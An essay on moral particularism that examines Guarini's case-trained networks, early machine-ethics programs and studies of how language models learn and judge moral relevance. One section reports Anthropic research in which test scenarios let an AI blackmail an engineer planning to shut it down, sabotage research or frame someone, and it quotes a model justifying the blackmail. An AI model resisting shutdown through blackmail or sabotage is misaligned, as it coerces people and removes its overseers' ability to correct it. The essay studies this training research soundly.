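Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes Guarini's first experiment, from 2006. Guarini trained a network on 22 short cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and innocent lives are saved, which Guarini labelled permissible. In another, Jack kills Jill and makes a lot of money, which he labelled impermissible. He then tested the network on 38 more cases. Wallach says it was relatively good at telling the permissible cases from the impermissible ones, but gives no percentage.

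The network could become biased against men or against women unless the training cases showed Jack and Jill doing the same things with the same verdicts. Whether the killer is Jack or Jill is about as clearly peripheral as shoelace colour. But nothing in the network marked the name as irrelevant before training, so the name affected its output whenever it happened to correlate with the verdicts. Guarini could prevent this by matching the cases only because he already knew that the names should not matter.

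People also revise their verdicts. They may notice that two cases differ in only one respect, and ask whether that difference is important enough to justify judging them differently. If it isn't, they have to reclassify one of the cases. According to Wallach, the network showed no ability to reclassify cases in this way, and it could not state a principle or give a reason for its verdicts. Guarini thought that more sophisticated moral machines would need these abilities.

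His later network, the Moral Case Classifier, receives a case one phrase at a time. It has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and 1 output unit. Another 24 units act as a simple working memory, storing the state of the hidden units and feeding it back when the next phrase arrives. Its vocabulary covers Jack and Jill, killing and allowing to die, six motives and eight consequences. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

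Guarini compared two ways of training such networks. In the first, the network got a verdict only at the end of each case. In the second, it learned to classify the case as the phrases came in. If the case is that Jill kills Jack in self-defence, the second method trains the network on the verdict after "Jill kills Jack" and again after the motive. The second method was always faster, and it worked for some networks that could not learn by the first. People may also learn more easily from a story if they can see how each new fact changes the verdict.

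In experiments reported in 2012, Guarini used 59 training cases and 267 test cases. Some imitate an argument by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. She imagines that you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect yourself, and that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Some people accept the first claim but reject the second, because they think disconnecting the violinist is letting him die, whereas abortion is killing.

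Guarini trained the network to agree with these people. In four training cases someone allows another person to die and gains freedom from an imposed burden, and he labelled these permissible. In four others someone kills for the same freedom, and he labelled these impermissible. The network extended both verdicts perfectly, classifying all 33 test cases of the first type as permissible and all 33 of the second as impermissible. On this evidence, the first half of Dancy's suggestion is right, at least for a very small vocabulary. (Today's language models are vastly larger, and researchers have tested them on moral cases as well.)

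### Whether the network contains principles

To test the second half, Guarini examined how the network represented the cases. Each case produces a pattern of activity across the 24 hidden units, so he could treat it as a point in 24-dimensional space and measure which cases lie close together. The training had not specified which cases were similar, so their arrangement was a by-product of learning the verdicts.

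Guarini found that the points varied most along a direction that separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Killing, acting out of revenge and making many innocent people suffer tended to move a case towards the impermissible end. Self-defence, freedom from an imposed burden and the relief of extreme suffering tended to move a case towards the permissible end.

One case was in an unexpected place. Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden, and as a result she avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. The network classified this as impermissible, as Guarini had trained it to. But the point for this case was closer to the group of permissible cases than to the impermissible group. He measured closeness with a statistic called the Mahalanobis distance:

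D(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

Here x is the list of values for the case, m is the average for the group, and S records how the values in the group vary and how they vary together. A gap between x and m counts for less in directions where the group is more spread out.

Guarini's explanation is that killing counts against the act and freedom from the burden counts in its favour at both stages of the network's processing. Freedom outweighs killing in the hidden units, but killing outweighs freedom in the step from there to the output. Two further tests support this. When he entered only that Jack kills Jill, the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the word for killing with a meaningless filler and kept the freedom from a burden, the output was "permissible".

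Guarini concludes that the network contains implicit contributory standards, which are pro tanto principles. He means a weak version that fixes the direction in which a feature counts but not how much. If killing-for-freedom worked only as an indivisible whole, he argues, we could not explain why adding killing to a case moves it one way and adding freedom moves it the other.

On this measure, a case unlike either group tends to come out closer to the more spread-out group, so the odd position of Jill's case may partly reflect how varied the permissible cases were. Guarini accepts that other measures might give different results. The test with killing alone is also less striking than it sounds, because although Guarini says he never trained the network directly on a bare killing, he did train it to classify cases as they came in, and many of those cases begin with a killing.

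A bigger problem is that Guarini chose the verdicts. If his labels treat killing as always counting against an act, a network that learns them well will behave as if it does. A fairer test of Dancy's view would include a feature whose valence changes between contexts, such as deception in business and in the game Diplomacy. A network with hidden units could probably learn that as well. But neither result would show whether deception's valence actually changes, because the network can only learn the pattern in the labels.

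A particularist can also distinguish between a principle that describes what a network does and one that the network depends on. An equation can describe a planet's orbit, but the orbit doesn't depend on the equation. Guarini concedes part of this by using the word "implicit". He would reply that we need the standards to explain how the cases are arranged, which is a better reason to believe in them than that they happen to fit.

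### Why Guarini thinks learners need standards

Guarini has a more general argument that does not depend on his labels. If a feature's role in one case told you nothing about its role in any other, you could memorise that lying to a friend for money was wrong and that hurting a stranger to save his life was right, but you would have no basis for judging a case in which someone hurt a stranger for money. To judge the new case, you have to carry over something about pain and something about money from the old ones.

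This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that features have no standing at all outside particular cases, but not against Dancy, who says that some features are reasons by default. Guarini thinks Dancy introduced defaults partly to deal with this problem. If so, Dancy needs defaults to explain learning as well as to answer the flatness objection, and his trouble distinguishing a default reason from any other is more serious.

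Guarini adds to that problem with an example about people trapped in a cave because a large man is stuck in the only exit. In the first version, they can escape only by killing him. In the second, they have to wound him badly. In the third, they only have to ask him to make an effort. The first version seems morally more like the second than the third, and Guarini thinks this is because killing and wounding still count against what the people do, even if saving lives outweighs them.

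But his colleagues often ask him to explain why killing still counts in the first version. According to Dancy, a default reason needs explaining only when it doesn't count in its usual way, and here killing counts as usual. Dancy could answer that the colleagues want evidence that killing still counts, not an explanation of what makes it count. That seems a fair reply, but it means we cannot identify default reasons just by noticing when people ask for an explanation.

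Guarini's *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) connects standards with arguments from analogy. Cases can be more or less alike, and alike in some respects but not in others. He regards contributory standards as attempts to state those respects. To do this, they must be "surveyable", or short enough for someone to use in reasoning. If the full list of conditions under which promises count would fill a library, a true principle about promises might still exist, but nobody could use it to decide anything.

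This is also how Guarini explains why people reclassify cases. Someone who opposes abortion after rape may have an intuition that it resembles disconnecting the violinist, much as the network placed Jill's case near the permissible ones. He can judge the two differently without contradiction, but once he admits that they are alike, he has to point to a difference that matters or change one of his verdicts. The network encodes the similarity but cannot take this further step, because it cannot represent or produce reasons.

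Guarini thinks we need principles mainly to reflect on our judgements and argue about them, rather than to make them. A particularist could accept much of this. She could agree that killing is what distinguishes abortion from the violinist's case, and say that pointing this out is enough. Guarini would probably ask why we should point to killing rather than to the fact that the violinist is a musician. An answer that mentions only these two cases is unlikely to satisfy someone who disagrees.

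### Who supplied the relevant features

Guarini's network mostly avoided the problem about shoelaces because of the vocabulary he chose. Apart from the names, every phrase in it describes something that most people think can matter morally. The early programs in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines that behave ethically, had similar help.

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program called JEREMY, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. It counts only pleasure and displeasure, as utilitarianism requires. For each person an action affects, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant it will be, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results. If an action is very likely to be very pleasant for Ann and somewhat likely to be a little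 unpleasant for Bob, its score is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1.

The team then turned to Ross because they thought utilitarianism could require violating people's rights. But they complained that Ross does not say what to do when his duties conflict. Their next medical program, MedEthEx, learned how to resolve such conflicts from cases on which experts agreed. It dealt with one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind.

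The program used three duties from a medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: to avoid harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy. Experts rated how far each option satisfied or violated each duty, from 2 to −2. In one example, a patient refuses an antibiotic on long-standing religious grounds. Accepting his decision scores −2 for avoiding harm, because he will probably die without the drug, but 2 for autonomy, because the decision is fully his own. Trying again to change his mind scores −1 for autonomy. The experts judged that the health worker should accept his decision.

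The ratings allowed for 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them, along with four negative examples made by swapping the right and wrong options, and it learned a principle that covered the other 14. They used a method that learns logical rules because they found that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the scores could not capture how the duties interact. In this respect the program learned something particularists emphasise, that how much a consideration matters can depend on what else is present.

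MedEthEx could not learn from cases that autonomy matters, because its designers had built that in. There was also no way to enter irrelevant details, such as the patient's shoelaces, so the program could not mistakenly count them. Even the ratings required moral judgement, since someone had to decide whether a frightened patient's refusal was fully autonomous before the program could weigh it against anything else.

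Bruce McLaren's programs worked from cases instead of a ranking of duties. Truth-Teller, which he developed with Kevin Ashley in the 1990s, compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and listed the reasons they shared and the reasons they didn't. His later program, SIROCCO, took a description of a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieved similar past cases from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. It also retrieved provisions of the engineers' professional code that might apply. McLaren designed both programs to help people think about a problem and to leave the decision to them.

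SIROCCO's reasoning was closer to moral thinking as particularists describe it, but the program did not discover what was relevant either. The board's opinions had already linked certain facts to certain provisions of the code, and people had to describe each case in a restricted vocabulary before the program could use it. Reasoning from cases also sometimes relies on general standards. Ashley had earlier studied legal reasoning in terms of "factors" that favour one side or the other, and Guarini thinks these have much in common with contributory standards.

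*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) identifies 48 machines that meet its criterion of being explicitly sensitive to ethical variables, whether their designers programmed in a theory or trained them on data. When a machine has variables of this kind, its designer has usually settled much of what is central before the machine learns anything.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, imagine a network that learns to predict people's moral judgements from descriptions in their own words, without being given any categories to start from. It would need an enormous amount of data because it would have to consider every word, including the difference between "a" and "the", since any word might predict a verdict. It also might not be able to give reasons that people would recognise as reasons.

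Such a network starts with a flat landscape. With enough examples, it might find that words about pain predict verdicts much better than words about laces, and particularists could cite this as proof that a learner doesn't need a list of central features in advance. But the network would have learned only how people tend to judge. If the training stories happened to mention red laces mainly when someone was behaving badly, it could make the same kind of mistake about laces that Guarini's first network made about Jack and Jill.

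Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer to ask people which features matter and then use machine learning to find out how those features combine. Their example is choosing who should get a donated kidney. Many people in their surveys thought hospitals should consider how many dependants a patient has, or whether the patient has a record of violent crime, neither of which hospitals currently consider. This method takes the list of relevant features from the public instead of from philosophers, but it does not establish whether the public is right.

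### Moral education and excuses

In a passage that Tuck quotes, Brad Hooker argues that particularists cannot adequately account for moral education. Children start by learning general principles, he says, and telling them that what matters always depends on the circumstances would hardly help. Parents say that lying is bad, not that it is bad on this particular occasion. Even when they just say "don't do that", they mean that kind of act.

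Tuck replies that a principle can be useful for teaching without being true. Teachers of medicine and astrology passed on false rules for centuries. He thinks moral education aims to develop the skill of telling right from wrong, and that we should not assume this skill consists in knowing principles. He is right that Hooker's argument cannot show that there are true principles. Lance and Little, for example, could teach "lying is bad" as a defeasible generalisation.

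Hooker's remark about "that" is harder to answer. The girl who pulled the cat's tail has to know what kind of act her father means by "that". If he adds "you mustn't hurt animals", he tells her which feature to remember, and she needs far fewer examples than Guarini's network did to learn to ignore irrelevant features. He could also point out the relevant feature without a general statement, by saying "look, you're hurting her". But this helps only if the girl takes hurting to matter the next time as well.

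Hooker also imagines a society in which no one believes in general moral principles or uses them. He thinks the consequences would be terrible, because one purpose of morality is to make people more likely to keep to practices that benefit everyone. Self-serving excuses are an obvious threat to such practices. Suppose you promised to help a neighbour move house, but on the day you would rather stay in bed. If any feature can matter, you can point to the rain, to how casually you made the promise, or to how little furniture he has. He would find it hard to prove that none of these makes a difference.

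A follower of Ross can say that rain is no excuse unless it affects something on his list of duties. But the list only limits what people can appeal to, not how much weight they give it. Anderson and colleagues object that, without a way to settle conflicts between Ross's duties, people can justify whatever they feel like doing by insisting that the duty on their side is the most important one. For example, someone could justify staying in bed by appealing to the duty of self-improvement.

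Particularists can expose an excuse by comparing cases. For example, your neighbour can ask whether you would have accepted the same excuse from him. This works well when the two situations are clearly alike, but a particularist has to admit that some small difference might matter. People are good at finding differences in their own favour, so simple rules may be safer for people who are tempted, even if the rules are not strictly true.

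Tuck has two objections to Hooker's argument about society. The first is that no particularist wants to abolish social norms. A driver may break the speed limit to get someone to hospital, and nobody concludes that speed limits are useless. The second is that Hooker assumes a general truth about what is terrible in order to argue for general truths. The first objection is fair. The second seems mistaken, because a particularist could judge, without accepting any principle, that the collapse of trust in this one imaginary society would be terrible.

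Tuck also quotes Stephen Darwall, who argues that we can hold people accountable only for obligations that everyone can know about. This is a reason to have public standards, but not all of them have to be principles. Courts publish past decisions as well as statutes, and people can appeal to both. Hooker's argument is most convincing as advice about what a society should teach and expect.

### Tuck's two gaps

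Tuck thinks that comparing cases doesn't explain how anyone knew anything about morality before they had cases to compare, or how people decide what to do in a situation entirely unlike any they have met.

The first gap is that learning from cases doesn't explain where the verdicts on those cases come from. Guarini supplied the verdicts used to train his network, and experts supplied those for MedEthEx. Children get many of theirs from adults, but the adults had to get theirs from somewhere too. Generalists have a similar problem, since they need to explain how anyone first knew that a principle was true. Ross answered that the principles were self-evident, and a particularist could say the same of verdicts about particular acts, without appealing to principles.

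The second gap is partly a problem about relevance. Every new situation resembles earlier ones in countless ways. If doctors had to decide for the first time whether to switch off a ventilator, they could compare doing so with killing, with letting someone die, or with turning off a lamp. Past cases can guide them only if they know which of these similarities matter. A generalist with true principles would be better off here, unless the new situation involves a kind of consideration that the principles leave out.

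Imagination might supply cases that experience has not. *Moral particularism and the role of imaginary cases* (2016) uses John Dewey's account of imagination to explain how we can learn from invented cases without giving up Dancy's particularism. But a particularist cannot assume that a feature will count in real life as it does in the story. Thinking about Thomson's violinist may still lead someone to notice that a burden was forced on a pregnant woman, and then to reconsider her situation. But that person would already need some ability to judge the violinist's case, so imagination does more to fill the second gap than the first.

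The first gap may be smaller than it looks, at least for pain. A child knows what it is like to be hurt and to want the pain to stop before anyone tells her that hurting others is wrong. When her father points to the cat, she already has some idea why its pain might matter, without needing a principle or a store of decided cases. She doesn't have the same head start with promises, which she has to learn about from other people. Guarini's network had no such head start even with killing, and began with only his labels.

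## Rules, cases and relevance in language models

A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude begins its moral training with more prior learning than Guarini's network had. It first learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing, in which people complain about pain and broken promises far more often than about shoelaces. It therefore learns a good deal about what people treat as important before its developer trains it to behave well, using written principles, examples of good behaviour or both.

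This lets researchers compare rules with cases on a much larger scale than Guarini could. But those who have done so were not testing particularism, and their methods usually combine rules and cases.

### What developers write down

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that the company wants its models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

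OpenAI also removed a lot of detailed guidance, but most of it was about style, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), so its removal need not mean a move from rules to judgement. OpenAI now thinks the manner of a reply should depend on each user's language, culture and preferences. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ruled out using its models for severe harms such as crimes against humanity. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these strictest prohibitions unchanged. He thinks the document still consists of principles and rules of action.

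Mowshowitz thinks some of what OpenAI removed was more than style. The old version included an instruction for models to love humanity, and he thinks OpenAI should have made it more prominent. So he and OpenAI disagree about whether that instruction is central or peripheral, and the five values do not settle the disagreement.

The values resemble Ross's list of duties. They often conflict, as Mowshowitz points out, and someone who knows all five still has to work out which facts in a situation bear on them. OpenAI uses worked examples to help with this. In one, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby for under $20. The user has never told the model about any allergies, but an old order confirmation in the user's email mentions a severe peanut allergy. In the good response, the model finds a restaurant and, before ordering, asks whether to add a note about the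 allergy. In one bad response it ignores the allergy, and in another it tells the restaurant about it without asking the user.

The same email would be irrelevant if the user wanted a haircut. No general statement about care or honesty mentions peanuts, so the example gives guidance that the values alone cannot. *SpecEval* (2025) notes that an earlier Model Spec also contained examples of good and bad responses. These examples are a small collection of decided cases, and their quality matters as much as it does in law. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. A model could learn to get such cases right without learning which reason would decide a harder one.

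In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say that OpenAI revises the Model Spec partly because it finds "new cases that require specification". Dancy thought this kind of patching might never end. But OpenAI's continued additions don't show that its guidance could never be complete, and incomplete guidance can still be useful.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has a comparable document called a constitution. An earlier version relied on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgement about situations, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). The announcement *Claude's new constitution* says the new version explains Anthropic's values and the reasons for them. Anthropic still gives Claude specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, but wants it to recognise that their deeper purpose is safe and ethical behaviour. This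 resembles Väyrynen's idea that a principle holds because of some underlying basis. Someone who knows why a guideline exists is more likely to recognise an exception that it doesn't state.

### Training on verdicts and training on reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training older Claude models not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In two others, the AI could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

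The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 cases similar to the tests. In every case, the AI had an unethical way to reach its goal and did not take it. The average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new responses by instructing the model to think about its values, and removed those instructions before training on the responses. The AI again avoided the unethical option in every example, but tended to explain why. After this training, the rate was about 3%.

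A larger set of such examples brought it down to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered a wider range of problems. The model apparently did not apply what it had learned about one kind of temptation to others.

Training on ethical advice generalised further. In these examples the user, not the AI, could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gives careful advice about the dilemma. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of cases resembling those tests. The resulting model also did better on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour than models trained on the test-like cases.

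Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, and that doing both seems to work best. This supports generalism less than it seems to, because the advice also consists of cases. It differs in giving reasons for its verdicts, but a particularist can give reasons too. She can say that using the affair would coerce the engineer without claiming that coercion counts against every act.

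However, written principles helped to produce the advice. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved in 19% of cases instead of about 1%. The trained model may have succeeded because it had learned principles or because it had become better at noticing things like coercion, and the experiment does not show which.

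The result fits particularly well with Lance and Little's view that explaining a verdict commits you to a generalisation, even if it has exceptions. If so, an explained verdict gives a learner a generalisation to apply to the next case, whereas a bare verdict leaves her to guess. But this is a point about learning, and it would hold even if the connections that help a learner were only approximately true.

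Anthropic has also tried training models without cases that resemble the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories are cases of a kind, and their narrators explain why the characters act as they do, but they were not about blackmail. The model's rate of blackmail still fell from 65% to 19%. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises a related experiment in which teaching models the content of their written guidance improved how they generalised from later training.

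Some of the models' failures involved a detail about as peripheral as shoelace colour. On the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the researchers gave the AI in the story a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. Guarini's first network made a similar mistake about Jack and Jill, but Claude's mistake may have a different cause. Kutasov and colleagues think that an unfamiliar name makes the model less likely to act as the character its safety training gave it. If they are right, the name affects which character the model plays, but not necessarily which facts it treats as reasons.

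Varying irrelevant details during training helped a little. The researchers took conversations in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied instructions and descriptions of software tools that the model did not need. The model then improved faster on the blackmail test and the others, plausibly because it became less likely to connect good behaviour with one kind of setting. The researchers had to know which details to vary and which to keep, as Guarini did when he matched the names.

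These successes have not solved the general problem. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside language models, has found that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

A model can generalise poorly even when it notices what matters, so we can't tell from bad behaviour alone whether it knows what is relevant. In a typical response that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the AI recognises that using the engineer's affair as leverage could be blackmail, but goes ahead because it gives more weight to its goal of serving American interests. If we take this explanation at face value, the AI identified the relevant feature and misjudged its importance.

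### Asking models what matters in a story

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six language models and a group of people short stories that ended in a moral question. Each respondent listed up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance, and explained why each one mattered. They also recommended an action and said what else they would want to know.

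Other people then compared the answers in pairs, without an official list of correct features. For each question, the researchers used these comparisons to estimate a score β for every model, with the human answers set at 0. The chance that an assessor prefers a model's answer to the human one is then:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

A score of 0 gives an even chance, and a score of 0.33 gives about 58%.

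The first experiment used 12 stories from published research and 590 assessors. Four of the six models did better than people at identifying relevant features, and none did significantly worse on any question.

But Kilov and colleagues (2025) suspected that the stories had made the task too easy. People who write moral dilemmas usually leave out irrelevant details and use words like "steal" or "lie" that make the moral issue obvious. The stories might also have been in the models' training data. So the researchers prepared 12 unpublished stories, removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant details. In one, Carlos remembers his sister putting a pack of gum in her pocket before the family left a shop. There is no mention of stealing, and the added details include that it was the second Friday of the month.

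The second experiment had 586 assessors and also included answers from professional philosophers. The table converts the scores for identifying relevant features into percentages.

| Respondent | Chance of beating the human answer, published stories | Chance of beating the human answer, new stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
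| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not included | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features in the new stories. But no model did significantly worse than people at giving reasons for the features it had listed or at reaching a conclusion. The models mainly had difficulty identifying which features mattered and how much.

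The philosophers did no better than other people on any question. This counts against the view that studying moral principles improves this skill, although assessors without philosophical training might not have recognised a better answer.

The differences between models and people are modest, and the comparison favored people because the researchers picked the best of several human answers for each story but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it cannot by itself explain why the models did worse relative to people in the second. That experiment changed the stories, their wording and the amount of irrelevant detail all at once, so it doesn't show that irrelevant detail in particular caused the decline.

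### Adding noise to a thousand cases

A year later, four of the same researchers and a new colleague tested newer models with a different method. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 stories. They reasoned that a model should name the same morally relevant features before and after someone adds details that don't matter. This method requires no human assessors or second model to judge the answers.

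GPT-5.4 wrote the stories, which covered five broad kinds of moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity) in settings from family life to society at large. In one, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide the care of its older members. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, partly because the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work. Her father thinks the tradition holds the family together.

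The researchers added five kinds of noise. Three were pleasant, unpleasant and neutral short narratives placed before the story. The fourth was an unrelated conversation between a user and a chatbot. For the fifth, GPT-5.4 added irrelevant details to the story itself, such as the Patels hearing a clock tick and a spoon tap a glass.

Eight models listed the relevant features of each version three times, and the researchers combined the three lists. A separate program turned each feature into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that features with similar meanings had vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the similarity is:

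cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. The researchers matched each feature in one list with the most similar feature in the other and averaged the similarity scores.

Answers to unrelated stories had an average similarity of 0.61, because all moral answers share some vocabulary. This baseline ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 for individual models. With noise added, the models' average similarity to their original answers was between 0.80 and 0.86, and every model stayed about 0.16 or more above its baseline. A much smaller model, which the researchers included to check that the method could detect failure, fell to around or below the baseline in several conditions.

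The noise did change how many features most models listed. Kilov and colleagues (2026) think the models were mainly dividing up the same moral content differently, but they accept that their measure might be too coarse to detect a real change.

That possibility matters a great deal for the flatness objection. Suppose a model lists ten features after the noise is added. Nine each match its original answer with a similarity of 0.86, but the tenth is the ticking clock, and its best match is only 0.61. The average is (9 × 0.86 + 0.61) / 10, or about 0.84, well within the range the researchers count as stable. So the test can show that a model has kept track of the story, but it could easily miss a model that treats one absurd detail as morally important.

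It would also help to know how similar a model's answers are when given the same clean story twice. Without that figure, we know that 0.85 is much better than the floor, but not how close it is to the best score a model could get.

### Why the results differ

The 2026 paper presents its result as more optimistic than the 2025 one, but both could be right. The newer models are probably better. The task was also easier in one respect, because GPT-5.4 had instructions not to change the existing wording when it added details. The noisy version of the Patel story therefore still contains a sentence about the ritual pressuring women to do unpaid work, which a model can find however many details were added. In the story about the gum, a model has to recognise theft from a description of a girl putting something in her pocket.

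The two studies also measure different things. The 2025 study had people judge whether one answer was better than another. MORPH-1K compares a model only with itself, so a model that missed the same important feature both times could still score highly. Kilov and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a model could also score well by giving a generic list every time. They rely on earlier comparisons with people for evidence that models do well on clean stories.

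Researchers could test this directly by giving the newer models the 2025 stories and asking people to compare the answers. If the models did well, they would have improved at finding what matters without help from the wording. If they did badly, their stability in the later study would mostly come from holding on to what a story already makes obvious.

### What a test of relevance assumes

Both studies depend on a prior judgement that certain details do not matter. The flatness objection is about this judgement, although neither paper mentions particularism. The 2025 paper says that people who find someone injured in the street immediately see that the injury matters and disregard details such as the day of the week or the person's clothing. Little used nearly the same examples to argue that any feature can matter.

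A particularist can agree that the injured person's clothes don't matter in this situation without claiming that clothes never matter. She thinks we can make such judgements about particular situations without principles.

One of the 2025 stories shows why she might refuse to. Ethan volunteers at a cat rescue and visits a family that wants to adopt a cat. The three children are thin, and their threadbare clothes are full of small holes. He reports that the home is unsuitable, and his boss tells him not to mention what he saw to anyone else. The question is what he should do next. The children's clothes may be a sign of poverty or neglect, so a model that had learned to ignore clothing would miss something important.

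Ross could say the same, because the clothes matter only as evidence that the children may need help. The story is therefore a good argument against a list of details that we can always ignore, but not against a list of features that matter in their own right. The studies' request for "morally relevant" features did not separate direct from indirect relevance, so a model could reasonably include the clothes on either view.

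Labels can also be wrong in a particular case. In the noisy version of the Patel story, Anika "works as a nurse". The researchers treat this as an irrelevant addition, but the family is arguing about who should look after its older members. Anika's training might make her better at it than an agency's staff, or she might already spend all day caring for people. A model's mention of her job might therefore pick out a relevant fact that the researchers mislabelled.

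The researchers partly anticipated this. For their noisier stories, they asked GPT-5.4 to add features that might be morally relevant in other circumstances but not in these. That request makes sense only if relevance depends on context, which particularists and most generalists accept. Two experts checked a sample, and after 30 stories they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant.

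Nobody checked all 1,000 stories in this way, so the researchers needed something more general. Their instructions to GPT-5.4 had a space for a "nonmoral feature", which sorts features into kinds before anyone has looked at the story. They also accepted a changed story only if it had a lower proportion of moral to non-moral language, which they measured with a dictionary that scores more than 3,000 words. But such a dictionary gives a word the same score wherever it appears, so a plain description of thin children in worn clothes could score as non-moral, even in a story about neglect.

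A particularist can accept these methods as rules of thumb. She can agree that background noises rarely matter in family arguments, and expect a few wrong labels among a thousand stories to make little difference to the average. For this she needs only a statistical expectation, not a list of everything that could matter. But Crisp could ask her why the expectation is so reliable, which was his original question about harm and Tuesdays.

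She also has to assume the story leaves out nothing important. The ticking clock would matter if one of the older relatives found the noise unbearable. Readers assume nothing like that is true, much as Holton's "that's it" rules out further relevant facts. Hicks's minimal particularist thinks no finite description guarantees a verdict, but she can make the same assumption when she reads a story.

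Adding a detail can itself disturb this assumption because, as the 2025 paper points out, we normally expect whatever a storyteller mentions to matter. Readers told that Anika is a nurse may wonder why the writer mentioned it. A model that lists her job might therefore be making a reasonable guess about the writer's intentions rather than a moral mistake.

Because MORPH-1K adds only details that should make no difference, it tests half of the skill particularists care about. A model that always ignored shoelaces would pass, and so would one that ignored them only when they were irrelevant. To tell these models apart, researchers could write pairs of stories. In one, Sam walks through town in red laces and nothing depends on their colour. In the other, a gang attacks anyone who wears red. A competent model should mention the laces only in the second story.

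Even this would not show whether the model judged as a particularist or as a generalist would. A model with a fixed list of directly relevant features could reach the right answer by working out that the laces would lead to a beating. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a story in which the colour matters in its own right. McKeever and Ridge say particularists have never provided such an example, and nobody could label the correct answer without first taking a side in the dispute.
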